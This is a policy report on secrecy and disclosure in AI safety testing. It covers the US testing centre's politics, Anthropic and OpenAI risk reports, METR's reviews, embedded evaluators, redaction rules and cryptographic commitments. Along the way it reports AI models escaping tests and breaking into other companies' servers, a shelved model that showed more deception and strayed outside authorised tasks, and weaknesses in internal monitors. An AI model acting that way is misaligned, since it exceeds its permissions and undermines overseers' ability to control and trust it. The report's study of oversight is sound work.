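CAISI was also losing at least the appearance of independence. On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing a story in The Information, reported a plan to move three of CAISI's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A senior Commerce official said Lutnick had invited the two men six months earlier to help run the centre. That would have been before CAISI announced its 40 evaluations in May.

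In November the Associated Press reported that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), relied on two anonymous former government officials. It also described a weak organisation, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. One director lost the job within days in April, the next resigned after a few months, and the head of its parent institute was standing in. Its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

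Critics worried that officials might alter or tone down findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that working closely with the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could happen, because an adviser who works near the president can deliver bad news quickly but can also face pressure to soften it. If the centre publishes nothing, outsiders won't know when someone removes a dissent from its work, just as readers of the 2002 summary on Iraq couldn't see that dissents were missing.

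### Sorting the suspicions

In *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londoño (2026) argued that secrecy lets people speculate that a company won approval through cronyism or political standing, or because evaluators ignored a serious flaw. People can have similar doubts when the government blocks a model, as it did with Fable 5. Londoño didn't claim that these suspicions were true, and accepted that officials should withhold details that would help attackers.

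Londoño also thought that a framework that raises more questions than it answers is worse than none. This goes too far because it treats reassurance as the main purpose of testing. A secret test can find a flaw in time for the company to fix it, which protects people who never hear about the test, even though it can't give them a good reason to feel safer.

The public evidence justifies some of the suspicions. People have good reason to think that officials are withholding harmless information, because officials refused to publish even a definition that, according to the leaks, is too vague to help anyone. People can also reasonably doubt that the framework is entirely voluntary. Lawyers at Skadden warned that companies that stay out may be at a disadvantage when they seek government contracts or a place among the trusted partners (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, in *New AI Executive Order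 Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*). Ten days after signing an order that disclaimed any licensing requirement, the administration also showed that it could force a model offline by other means.

Some companies know more about the rules than others, though it is unclear whether this is favouritism. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that critics feared the government was quietly deciding who would get a head start. But most companies don't make models powerful enough for the framework to cover, so officials may have had a good reason to invite only some.

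The choice of trusted partners is open to the same doubt. The index indicates that the partners' names came from confidential customer lists, which makes it less likely that officials just picked their friends. Officials could still have removed names they disliked. A list of rejected partners, with reasons, would be better evidence than the list of approved ones.

The June controls may have been retaliation. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Politico also reported that Anthropic had resisted a government request to withdraw Fable voluntarily. But officials asked OpenAI to restrict its models in the same month, and OpenAI had no reported dispute of this kind. Officials also lifted Anthropic's controls after 18 days, which would be short for a punishment.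 Genuine concern about jailbreaks and a desire to retaliate could both have played a part, and the June test results would help show how much each mattered.

Outsiders can't tell whether the evaluators have been lenient. If they have, corruption could be the cause, but an organisation with $10 million a year and no permanent director could also miss a serious flaw while doing its best.

The plaintiffs base their suspicions mainly on the administration's record. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, accuses it of making companies compete for favourable treatment and of punishing AI companies that set limits on the use of their technology. A bad record is a fair reason to consider a problem more likely from the start, but it can't show that something is wrong with a particular test.

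Deana El-Mallawany, the plaintiffs' lead lawyer, told Marcus that secret rules known only to a few powerful people are "fertile ground for corruption", which is a warning about what secrecy makes possible. The plaintiffs are similarly careful in the complaint, where they argue that the public can't tell whether favouritism affects who gets access. The headline of Hale (2026), *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, turns this argument into an allegation that the administration "could be using" the framework to hide corruption.

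Someone who believes that officials created the framework to hide corruption, or are concealing a dangerous result to help a favoured company, holds a conspiracy belief. The belief could turn out to be true, but neither the leaks nor the lawsuit has produced evidence of a bribe, a falsified score or a dangerous result that officials ignored. For now, it goes well beyond what outsiders know.

### Commentators and the public

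All of these suspicions come from people who follow AI policy closely. Marcus joked that conspiracy theorists might start to wonder what the government was hiding, but gave no example of one who had. Londoño said secrecy could increase public distrust, and Forlini thought it might not inspire confidence, but neither offered evidence that public opinion had changed.

There seems to be no poll on the framework, the lawsuit or the end of CAISI's reports. The June controls are the easiest part of the story to notice because people lost a product they were using. Yet in Verasight's poll that month, taken while Fable 5 was offline, more than half of respondents didn't know enough about the dispute to take a side. A seven-page policy document probably attracted even less attention.

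The main campaigners reach a small audience. Protect Democracy told the court that its newsletter had about 48,000 subscribers and its Bluesky account had more than 127,000 followers. Even if the two groups did not overlap and everyone in them was American, they would make up fewer than one in a thousand US adults. National news outlets reach many more people. CBS News reported on 10 September that the framework was still hidden as concerns about AI threats grew. Nobody has measured how many of its readers concluded that the government was covering something up.

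If a later poll finds more distrust, break-ins by AI models will be a strong alternative to secrecy as the explanation. In July, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems during tests. The Associated Press linked the public's growing anxiety to reports of out-of-control AI agents, not to the missing framework. A person who read about the break-ins might well trust government testers less for failing to prevent them, without knowing or caring that the testers' rules were secret.

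## Company test results and outside reviewers

AI companies publish far more about their tests than the US government does, but they decide what to leave out. In 2026 a few outsiders read both the published and private versions of the same documents. Most of this evidence concerns Anthropic, so it may not apply to companies that show outsiders less.

### What Anthropic published

A system card describes one model at its release. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report assesses the danger from the company's models together, including some that only its own staff use.

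The report contains a good deal of bad news. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, the company raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models, which pursue aims their makers did not intend, from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in one of its automatic filters and revised its rating for known chemical and biological weapons accordingly.

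*Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists other awkward admissions by Anthropic. In one case, AI agents with access to sensitive resources had worked without restrictions or monitoring. In another, the company had trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run. Mowshowitz gave Anthropic credit for candour, provided it had not left out the worst, which only someone with private access could check.

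### The October review

Jurkovic and colleagues partly checked it in a review published for METR on 20 October. They covered the section on misalignment and worked only from Anthropic's internal version, which contained examples missing from the public one. They called their review "relatively lightweight". They could compare the two versions of the argument but couldn't inspect the monitoring systems it described. After Anthropic commented on a draft, they made minor changes but didn't change their conclusions.

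Anthropic based its case in that section on eight claims, including that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment was unlikely, and that the company's safeguards would probably limit the harm from most kinds of it.

METR's best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July 2026, as Anthropic had concluded. It based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and gave less weight to the safeguards and alignment training. Jurkovic and colleagues called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

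After seeing the withheld examples, METR thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold them, since examples of a monitor's failures could help someone evade it. But the cuts still made the company look better, and a careful reader of the public version would have trusted the monitoring too much. METR's review corrected that impression without revealing the examples.

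METR's agreement is also less reassuring than it sounds, because it rested on the model's limited abilities. Anthropic has released more capable models since July, and the judgement has to be made again for each of them.

### Other reviews of the same company

METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict in May on Anthropic's February risk report. The review covered the risk that a model could automate research and development. METR agreed with Anthropic that this risk was very low but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model, and METR objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no" when it summarised the results.

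METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic based on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because of information that had emerged since the model's release, including the results of METR's own tests. A reader who saw only that METR had endorsed the conclusion would not have known that its agreement depended on information from outside the report.

In November METR examined the research question again with much more access. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. The two judgements are compatible because the threshold is meant to give warning before the danger arrives.

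METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative, saying the material could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still share its main conclusions, and it added a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Even with the full record, METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's own researchers were uncertain too.

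These reviews give no sign that Anthropic was hiding a catastrophe. They show that a company can reach a defensible conclusion through a weak argument, and that readers of the public version may not be able to tell how weak the argument is.

### An incident found by preparing for a review

Some information is missing from the public record because the company doesn't have it either. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts (records of what the models did) because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly.

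Anthropic's earlier search missed a set of transcripts. According to the company's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff came across them in August while gathering material for METR, and found a fourth incident, from January. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, more than 3,000 times as many as before. Its software selected 9.2 million for Claude to examine more closely, and this review found no further case of similar or worse severity.

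METR's request for evidence had therefore improved the public record before METR could read the missing transcripts. Such requests give a company a reason to check its files before someone else does.

Companies can also disclose an incident accurately and still explain it too favourably. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a criticism by Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, of a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that the incidents were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration and not as evidence of misaligned goals. The company later retreated from the letter, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that it could have handled the matter better. Everyone agreed that a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet, but outsiders need the transcripts to judge why the models then broke into real systems.

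### A shelved model and a restricted discovery

Companies usually publish test results when they release a model, so a model that fails its tests may leave no public record. If a company trains ten models, shelves two that fail and publishes a report on each of the other eight, a reader of those reports could easily conclude that the company never builds an unsafe model.

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it after internal safety tests. The public learned of this through *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, a Reuters story of 28 September 2026 that relayed the Wall Street Journal's reporting. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Journal reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

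These facts are consistent with OpenAI's tests working and OpenAI acting on the results even to its own disadvantage, but they leave open how many earlier models failed without a newspaper finding out. OpenAI later wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases, and a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. To judge how much had improved, outsiders would need both models' scores on the tests that the first one failed.

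Anthropic and OpenAI were more open about weaknesses their AI models had helped find in cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank transfers and private messages. The companies had informed the government, and in early December the *New York Times* reported that the National Security Agency had asked both to pause this research. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), published on 5 December, they announced no pause. They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

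The companies openly keep these findings secret, for an obvious reason. The public knows who holds them and roughly what they concern, but not which systems are affected. The companies also say that the weaknesses pose no immediate threat. Nobody outside can check that claim, although a bank's customers would most want to know whether it is true.

The early argument about cryptography was about how to handle a secret that everyone knew existed. The NSA reportedly wanted the companies to stop and limit further work to a small team. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), favoured careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research, because nobody can assume such discoveries will stay within one country or a few companies. The news about GPT-6.1 Astra left open the more basic question of what the tests had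 found.

A named OpenAI official explained the shelving, and the joint statement appeared only after the *Times* had reported the NSA's request, so neither case was simply openness or simply a leak. No pollster seems to have asked about either decision, and the statement is too recent for a poll to have measured its effect on trust.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside testers have mostly examined AI models through the kind of remote connection customers use. They can learn a lot about a model this way but very little about how a company supervises the AI agents that write its code and run its experiments. An embedded assessment gives outsiders access similar to an employee's to the company's systems, staff and documents, usually in its offices.

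*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the first two. In March 2026 one METR researcher spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several weaknesses the company hadn't known about. METR thought one of them would have been very hard to spot without knowing how Anthropic's infrastructure worked.

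The second assessment followed the break-in at Hugging Face. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating what its agents had done. They could ask how OpenAI had put together the data it gave them, and when the first set of transcripts had gaps, they asked for a fuller one. But they couldn't question the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. There was so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

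| Assessment | Evaluators | Length | An important limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2026 | One person from METR | Three weeks | Covered only part of the monitoring |
| OpenAI, July and August 2026 | METR and Redwood Research | Six days on site | No access to the model involved |
| Anthropic, from October 2026 | Six people from METR | Ongoing | Anthropic can still require some redactions |

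The third arrangement is more ambitious. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explained that the company couldn't publish everything relevant to safety, so it would let evaluators see the information and publish their own conclusions. Dmytro Sizov (2026), on the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, reports that METR's team has company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic also gave up the veto it had held over the October review.

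In each case the company voluntarily let the evaluators in. An Anthropic employee initiated the March exercise, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). That report came from a wider pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR had not designed the pilot to hold the companies robustly to account, but they couldn't block publication of the report. In October METR also found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed those affecting its live safeguards, but METR has not verified this, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026).

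Reviewers can also depend on AI companies for money. METR relies mainly on donations and has said that it doesn't take payment from AI companies for its evaluations. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture, a consulting firm, to place evaluators inside Anthropic, and that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. When it announced the arrangement, Anthropic conceded that the money should come from a pooled fund or the government, but neither source exists yet.

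Accenture was already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A month later, Anthropic listed what it wants from evaluators, including that they hold no shares in the company they evaluate and don't depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is big enough to survive without Anthropic's fees, but it might hesitate to announce that the models it uses in its work for clients are unsafe.

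### How hard the auditors looked

An outside review can mean someone reading a document for a few days or a team testing live systems for a year. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels to show how much confidence an audit can support.

At the first level, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time and accept much of what the company tells them. At the second, they see more private information, rely less on the company's word and examine the whole organisation. Higher levels require increasingly strong protection against deception. At the fourth, auditors check continuously, using methods that should work even if the company tries to fool them. The paper recommends the first level as a baseline for developers of frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

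The level describes the audit, not its result, so a company can fail badly at level four or pass easily at level one. A "low risk" finding at level one might mean that nobody found a problem in a few weeks with documents the company selected. The October review would sit near the bottom of this scale because it relied on a single internal report. Six people with continuing access could get further, but to reach the top they would also need ways to find out whether anyone was hiding evidence from them.

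A label of this kind could help people who will never read an audit, but it could mislead them if companies advertise "independently audited" prominently and put the level in small print.

### What the law requires

Most of these reviews are voluntary, but the law now requires some disclosure. Under the law, much of the most sensitive information goes to officials instead of the public.

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter give the European Commission's AI Office a detailed report on each of their most powerful models when they bring it to market, and also report serious incidents. The public gets only summaries, and only where these are needed to assess or reduce the risks. As Charnock and colleagues note, the code requires qualified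 independent evaluators to test the models. It allows exceptions, for instance when a company has searched for a suitable evaluator and found none. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the Commission could now evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and fine companies up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators were involved. They report serious safety incidents privately to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. They also send the office summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The state's public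 records law doesn't cover these reports, so journalists can't use it to obtain them.

SB 53 lets companies redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. A company that followed this rule couldn't remove dissents without showing that something had been taken out, whereas the 2002 public summary of the Iraq estimate omitted dissents with no such indication.

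New York's amended RAISE Act closely follows California's SB 53 and takes effect in January 2027. Large developers will have to publish their frameworks and report safety incidents within 72 hours. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would bring it closer to SB 53. The amendments dropped a ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

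Illinois went further on outside checks. According to Charnock and colleagues, its SB 315 (2026) requires large developers to explain publicly how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they have complied with the law. An audit could catch a company that ignores its own published framework, but a company whose framework is too weak could still pass.

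The European and Californian rules for model reports would not have covered GPT-6.1 Astra, because both apply when a company brings a model to market. California's office might learn about a shelved model if staff kept using it internally, but the public would not. Anthropic's risk report covers unreleased models, so it is more informative about them than the model reports California requires.

### Praise and criticism from a dependent reviewer

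The harshest critics think that voluntary reviews can do more harm than good. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, Anthropic can take back any authority METR has over it, and METR is too close to the people it reviews. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with comparable ties to a client might have to withdraw from the audit.

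Gyges wrote this in September, a month before Anthropic gave up its veto in the new arrangement. That change addresses part of the complaint about authority, but Anthropic can still choose not to renew METR's access. Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators with bank supervisors is therefore too generous, because a bank can't dismiss its government examiners.

Dependence on a company affects a reviewer's praise and criticism differently. Suppose companies make 100 safety claims, of which 80 are true. An independent reviewer endorses 76 of the true claims and 2 of the 20 false ones, so about 97 per cent of the endorsed claims are true. A reviewer who is afraid of losing access endorses all 80 true claims and 14 of the false ones, so about 85 per cent of the endorsed claims are true, hardly better than the 80 per cent a reader would expect without a review.

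The timid reviewer rejects 6 claims, all of them false, while the independent reviewer rejects 22, of which 4 are true. Criticism of a company deserves particular attention when the reviewer has reasons to be kind to it.

Judging by its published record, METR doesn't endorse nearly everything it reviews. It has called Anthropic's evidence inadequate, doubted its monitoring and suggested that the company might have crossed one of its own thresholds. These criticisms are believable partly because METR had something to lose by making them. Its agreement that the overall risk was low deserves more caution, and METR itself qualified it heavily. The danger Gyges describes is greatest when a company or a newspaper headline repeats that agreement but leaves out the criticisms and caveats.

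Voluntary access also creates a problem that reviewers' courage cannot solve. Charnock and colleagues point out that companies that let evaluators in may suffer for what they find, while companies that keep them out avoid that risk. They suggest several ways to limit the legal and reputational risk, including exit clauses that could let a company withdraw before evaluators publish. Such clauses might persuade nervous companies to take part, but they would also let companies withhold bad results, which outside review is supposed to prevent, and those with the worst results would have the strongest reason to withdraw.

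A legal duty would remove that choice, as Illinois has partly done. But the company there still hires its own auditor, and an auditor who wants to be rehired has a reason to be lenient. A pooled fund could pay the auditors without giving any one company control over their income, especially if someone other than the company chose them.

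## Which details to publish and which to withhold

Some parts of a safety evaluation are much more dangerous to publish than others. A list of working cyberattacks could help a criminal, while the name of the organisation that ran the test would help hardly anyone cause harm. Officials and companies often treat the whole evaluation as a single secret, but it makes more sense to judge each part separately, weighing how much it would help someone cause harm or cheat the test against how much it would help a sceptical reader judge the testers' work.

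In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, applied this approach to biology. Its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* recommends publishing the research question, the general method, the main findings and the study's limitations. It recommends sharing detailed descriptions of threats only with trusted experts, and specific weaknesses in a model only with the few people who need to act on them. The scheme doesn't cover the release decision, dissent or redactions, which matter most to a reader who suspects a cover-up.

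Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, offer a good rule for judging danger. They treated every disclosure as irreversible and considered the worst realistic harm instead of the typical one. But secrecy can also do irreversible harm, because a warning that arrives after a model's release can't influence the decision to release it.

| Item | Use to an attacker or a developer gaming the test | Use to a sceptical reader | Judgement | Basis |
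|---|---|---|---|---|
| That a test took place | Little, though it can reveal an unreleased model | Shows how many results are missing | Publish by a fixed deadline | Reasoning |
| Models covered | Can point to a weak model | Shows whether testers had the version on sale | Publish, with the version | Reasoning, and evidence that banks dressed up for stress tests |
| Testers and their access | Very little, if individuals stay anonymous | Shows their independence and what they couldn't see | Publish | Polls favour independent experts; the rest is reasoning |
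| Criteria | Little in general terms, more in a full marking scheme | Shows what the test leaves out | Publish in general terms | Evidence from bank stress tests |
| Threshold | Lets a developer aim just below it | Gives the word "passed" a meaning | Publish in words; a number may stay secret | Reasoning |
| Tasks | A great deal | Little for most people | Withhold, except for a harmless example | Reasoning and common practice |
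| Results | Exact scores may help; broad bands help less | Essential for judging the decision | Publish bands, and scores when safe | Evidence from vaccines that candour raises trust; reasoning on danger |
| Decision and reasons | Little, unless a reason describes a flaw | Shows whether the decision fits the results | Publish | Mixed evidence from Dutch regulators |
| Dissent | Little, unless it describes a method | Shows how close the decision was | Publish its size and direction | Reasoning, against some evidence that it lowers trust |
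| Number and grounds of redactions | Very little | Shows what kind of material is missing | Publish | Reasoning, against evidence that visible redactions raise suspicion |
| Date for review | Almost none | Provides a promise to check | Publish | Historical cases |

Most of these judgements rest on reasoning, and the evidence comes from subjects other than AI. If the only aim is to raise trust, that evidence counts against disclosing dissent and redactions. But an institution that won trust by hiding them, as the 2002 summary on Iraq hid its dissents, wouldn't deserve that trust.

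### Where the judgement is difficult

Evaluation reports should identify the version tested, not just the model's name, because companies test many versions before release. The reporting checklist in *Evaluation Cards* (2026) covers whether evaluators ran the test on earlier versions without reporting it, and whether the published results come from the released version. Without these disclosures, a company could test five versions and publish only the best score.

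"Independent testers examined the model" is similarly vague. In their January paper on outside access, Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access that a notice could cite. At the lowest level, testers can only question the model and read its answers. At the middle level, they also get substantial information about the model and a limited view of its internal workings. At the highest level, they can examine those workings fully and retrain the model. The time allowed also matters. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate one of Anthropic's models in 2025.

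Critics of secrecy disagree about whether to publish evaluation criteria. Londoño sees no justification for hiding them, while *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends protecting audit criteria against gaming. Both can be right, because "criteria" can mean either what is tested or how the results are scored. An agency can announce that it tests whether a model can break into a company's network unaided, and a developer who prepares for that by making the model safer has done what the agency wanted. Publishing a marking scheme that gives points for particular phrases or steps would let a developer raise the score without making the model safer.

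Test tasks are the easiest details to withhold from the public, but testers may also need to hide them from the company. Testers normally send the tasks to the company's own servers, where staff could read them and train the next model on the answers. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which the auditing group AVERI tested Google's Gemini on questions that Google couldn't see, while Google kept the model hidden from AVERI. Both relied on hardware that can prove which program it is running. The pilot left some things unverified, and AVERI still had to trust Google in parts of the process.

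The main choice about results is how much detail to publish. Maple and colleagues tested how well eight AI models resisted attempts to trick them into ignoring their safeguards. They published an overall grade for each model, and results for each type of harm averaged across all eight. Readers can see which model resists best overall and which harms are hardest to prevent, but not which model is easiest to trick into helping with a weapon.

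Maple and colleagues withheld the results only partly because of the danger. One of the member organisations had suggested publishing such sensitive results only with margins of error, and the researchers couldn't yet calculate reliable ones because their automatic grader made too many mistakes and they had only 24 basic questions for each type of harm. Requiring margins of error is useful for any tester, since a wrong score can mislead both the public and the company, and a later correction may reach fewer people.

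Under the Frontier Model Forum's proposal, how much testers publish would depend on the result. They would usually name the model, for example, but might leave the name out if they had found a flaw that could seriously increase the risk of biological attacks. That danger is real, but a missing name would suggest that the test had gone badly. Testers can avoid that signal by choosing, before the test, a level of detail that would be safe to publish even with the worst result. Maple and colleagues withheld the same kind of figures for every model, so the missing figures don't make any one model look worse.

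Some experts told the Forum that claiming a model lacks a dangerous ability requires more published evidence than other claims do. An agency can allow for this difference if every notice already includes the result, because readers then couldn't learn anything new about the result from a shorter report.

### Rules for redaction

A promise to redact only what is sensitive lets whoever does the redacting decide what counts as sensitive. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) marked down one company that had promised to publish its evaluations "with care taken to minimize information hazards", because the company could have set out its redaction criteria in advance. A stricter rule might require testers to withhold any instruction that would save an attacker more than a day's work, whether the model passes or fails.

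Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes a form for each thing that researchers withhold. A small committee, including someone independent of the study, would have to answer five questions:

- Who could misuse the material, and how?
- How likely is the harm, and how bad would it be?
- Would a milder measure work, such as removing a few details?
- What level of disclosure has the committee chosen?
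- On what date, or under what condition, will it reconsider?

The committee couldn't approve the restriction if any answer was missing. Its members would sign a public log showing what kind of material they had withheld and when they would review the decision, without revealing the material. Anyone could challenge the decision, and at least half of its reviewers would have to be new.

Navaie wrote this form for research papers, but a testing agency could use nearly all of it. The independent member is the hardest part to copy, since an agency that works with classified sources would need someone with a security clearance and no stake in the result. Nobody has tested whether such a form reduces suspicion, but it does make a bad redaction harder. An official who wants to hide an embarrassing score has to make up an attacker who could use it and sign that false claim.

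### A reviewer who reads the full version

Only a reviewer with access to the full document can check whether officials followed a redaction rule. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) is an example. Anthropic's report, which covered the risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6 would act against the company's interests, had five redactions. METR considered what Anthropic had cut, whether the stated reasons were accurate, whether the cuts fairly balanced the interests of the company and the public, and whether they affected any of METR's disagreements with the report.

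Anthropic had labelled four of the redactions as protecting intellectual property. METR found that one of the four contained no intellectual property, though it was commercially sensitive. It also thought that Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little downside. The redacted text had little influence on METR's conclusions. Findings this specific are more useful to readers than a general assurance that the redactions were appropriate.

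A reviewer won't always be so reassuring. In its October review of a later Anthropic report, METR thought less of the company's monitoring after reading the withheld examples. In the sabotage review, METR didn't judge whether the report should have included things that Anthropic had told it privately but left out of both versions. A reviewer who examines only the redactions will miss anything left out of the full report, and so needs to see the test records too.

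### Delayed release

Some details are dangerous to publish only for a limited time. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers could share a weakness more widely once they have fixed it, or after a set period such as 12 months. Navaie's scale of disclosure includes delayed publication, in which researchers immediately announce that the material exists and explain why they are withholding it.

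If disclosure depends on a repair, a company can delay disclosure by not making the repair. For an open-weight model, which anyone can download and keep, the repair may never reach all the copies. A fixed date avoids these problems, but 12 months is a long time in AI. Anthropic, for example, released Fable 5.1 in September 2026 and its successor in November. An agency could promise to publish after the repair or on the fixed date, whichever comes first, and require a new signed reason for any extension. The reason matters because a deadline can be postponed repeatedly. Two presidents in turn postponed the 2017 deadline for releasing the Kennedy files.

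### Confidential reports to legislators

Regulators and company boards can read material that the public can't. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends giving the full audit report to a company's board and sometimes to regulators. In especially serious cases, Charnock and colleagues would let evaluators send a largely unredacted report to a government body if the company hasn't dealt with the problem.

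This is little help when the government itself ran the test. A legislature is better placed to oversee a government agency because it can question officials, cut a budget or change the law. Research on confidential AI reports to legislators is hard to find, so the case for such reports rests mostly on reasoning. If members of both parties receive the full report on the same day, the opposition has a motive to look for faults, so its silence or agreement is more reassuring than praise from the president's party.

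Legislators are also busy, rarely know how to judge a cyber test, and may not be free to tell voters what they have read. Officials can mislead them, as the CIA's contact for the congressional inquiry into the Kennedy assassination did. The outside reviewer should therefore be able to write to the committee without going through the agency.

### Cryptographic commitments

A cryptographic commitment lets an institution prove later that it hasn't changed a secret document. It usually relies on a hash function, a public procedure that turns any file into a short string of characters. The same file always produces the same string, but changing a single comma produces a different one.

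Suppose an agency decides in February that a model fails its cyber test if it scores 60 or more. The agency writes this in a file, adds a long run of random characters and publishes the hash of the file. In March a model scores 62. A year later the agency publishes the file, and anyone can hash it and compare the result with the published hash. If officials had secretly raised the cut-off to 65 so that the model would pass, the new file wouldn't match. The random characters stop outsiders from finding the cut-off early by trying every number from 0 to 100. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) calls the protection against changing the file "binding" and the protection against guessing its contents "hiding".

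Anthropic (2026) uses the method for flaws that its models find in other people's software. On 2 November its public ledger had 7,349 entries. At first an entry shows only a hash and a date. Once Anthropic has reported the flaw to the software's maintainers, the entry also shows the flaw's severity. When the disclosure period ends, it also shows which software is affected. If Anthropic withdraws an entry, the hash stays on the list with a mark.

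Without those marks, a dishonest agency could commit to two reports, one in which the model passes and one in which it fails, and later reveal whichever suited it. Readers can catch this only if every commitment stays visible and the agency has to account for the ones it never opens.

The dates are less reliable because Anthropic takes them from its own records, and they can be earlier than the day it computed the hash. Outsiders know only that the hash existed when they first saw it. The design in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) gets a timestamp from an outside authority instead. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) also notes that a trivial change produces a different hash even if the meaning is the same, so an agency that corrected a spelling mistake in its committed file would appear to have tampered with the evidence.

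A matching hash doesn't show that a document is true. Anthropic reported 3,225 of its findings directly to maintainers, without a check by outside security firms, and warns that some may be false alarms. A matching hash wouldn't reveal which ones are. Commitments are most useful for rules that an agency sets before a test, such as a threshold or a redaction rule, because the main worry with those is that someone will change them afterwards. A commitment to the test report would prevent later editing, but not a careless or dishonest first draft.

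### Four levels of public reporting

In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock and colleagues describe four levels of public reporting for outside reviews of AI companies:

1. Evaluators publish nothing, not even that the review took place.
2. They publish a statement that it took place, with the company's name, the purpose and the dates.
3. They publish a summary of the scope, main findings, access, limitations and recommendations.
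4. They publish a detailed report that also includes the methods and the evidence for each finding.

Stating only that a confidential review took place discloses its existence but can create a false sense of security, because people may assume the company did well. A summary of the results corrects that impression, though readers still can't examine the evidence. Charnock and colleagues recommend a detailed report at least every three months.

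They also want evaluators to keep editorial control. The company would have a limited time to point out factual errors and ask for narrow redactions, but couldn't remove a finding because it was unfavourable. Evaluators would then state whether any redaction mattered to their conclusions. Earlier reviews fell short of this. When METR and Redwood Research investigated OpenAI's agents, OpenAI had the right to redact any non-public information except an agreed description of the review. In METR's report on four companies, some supporting context was removed without each removal being marked.

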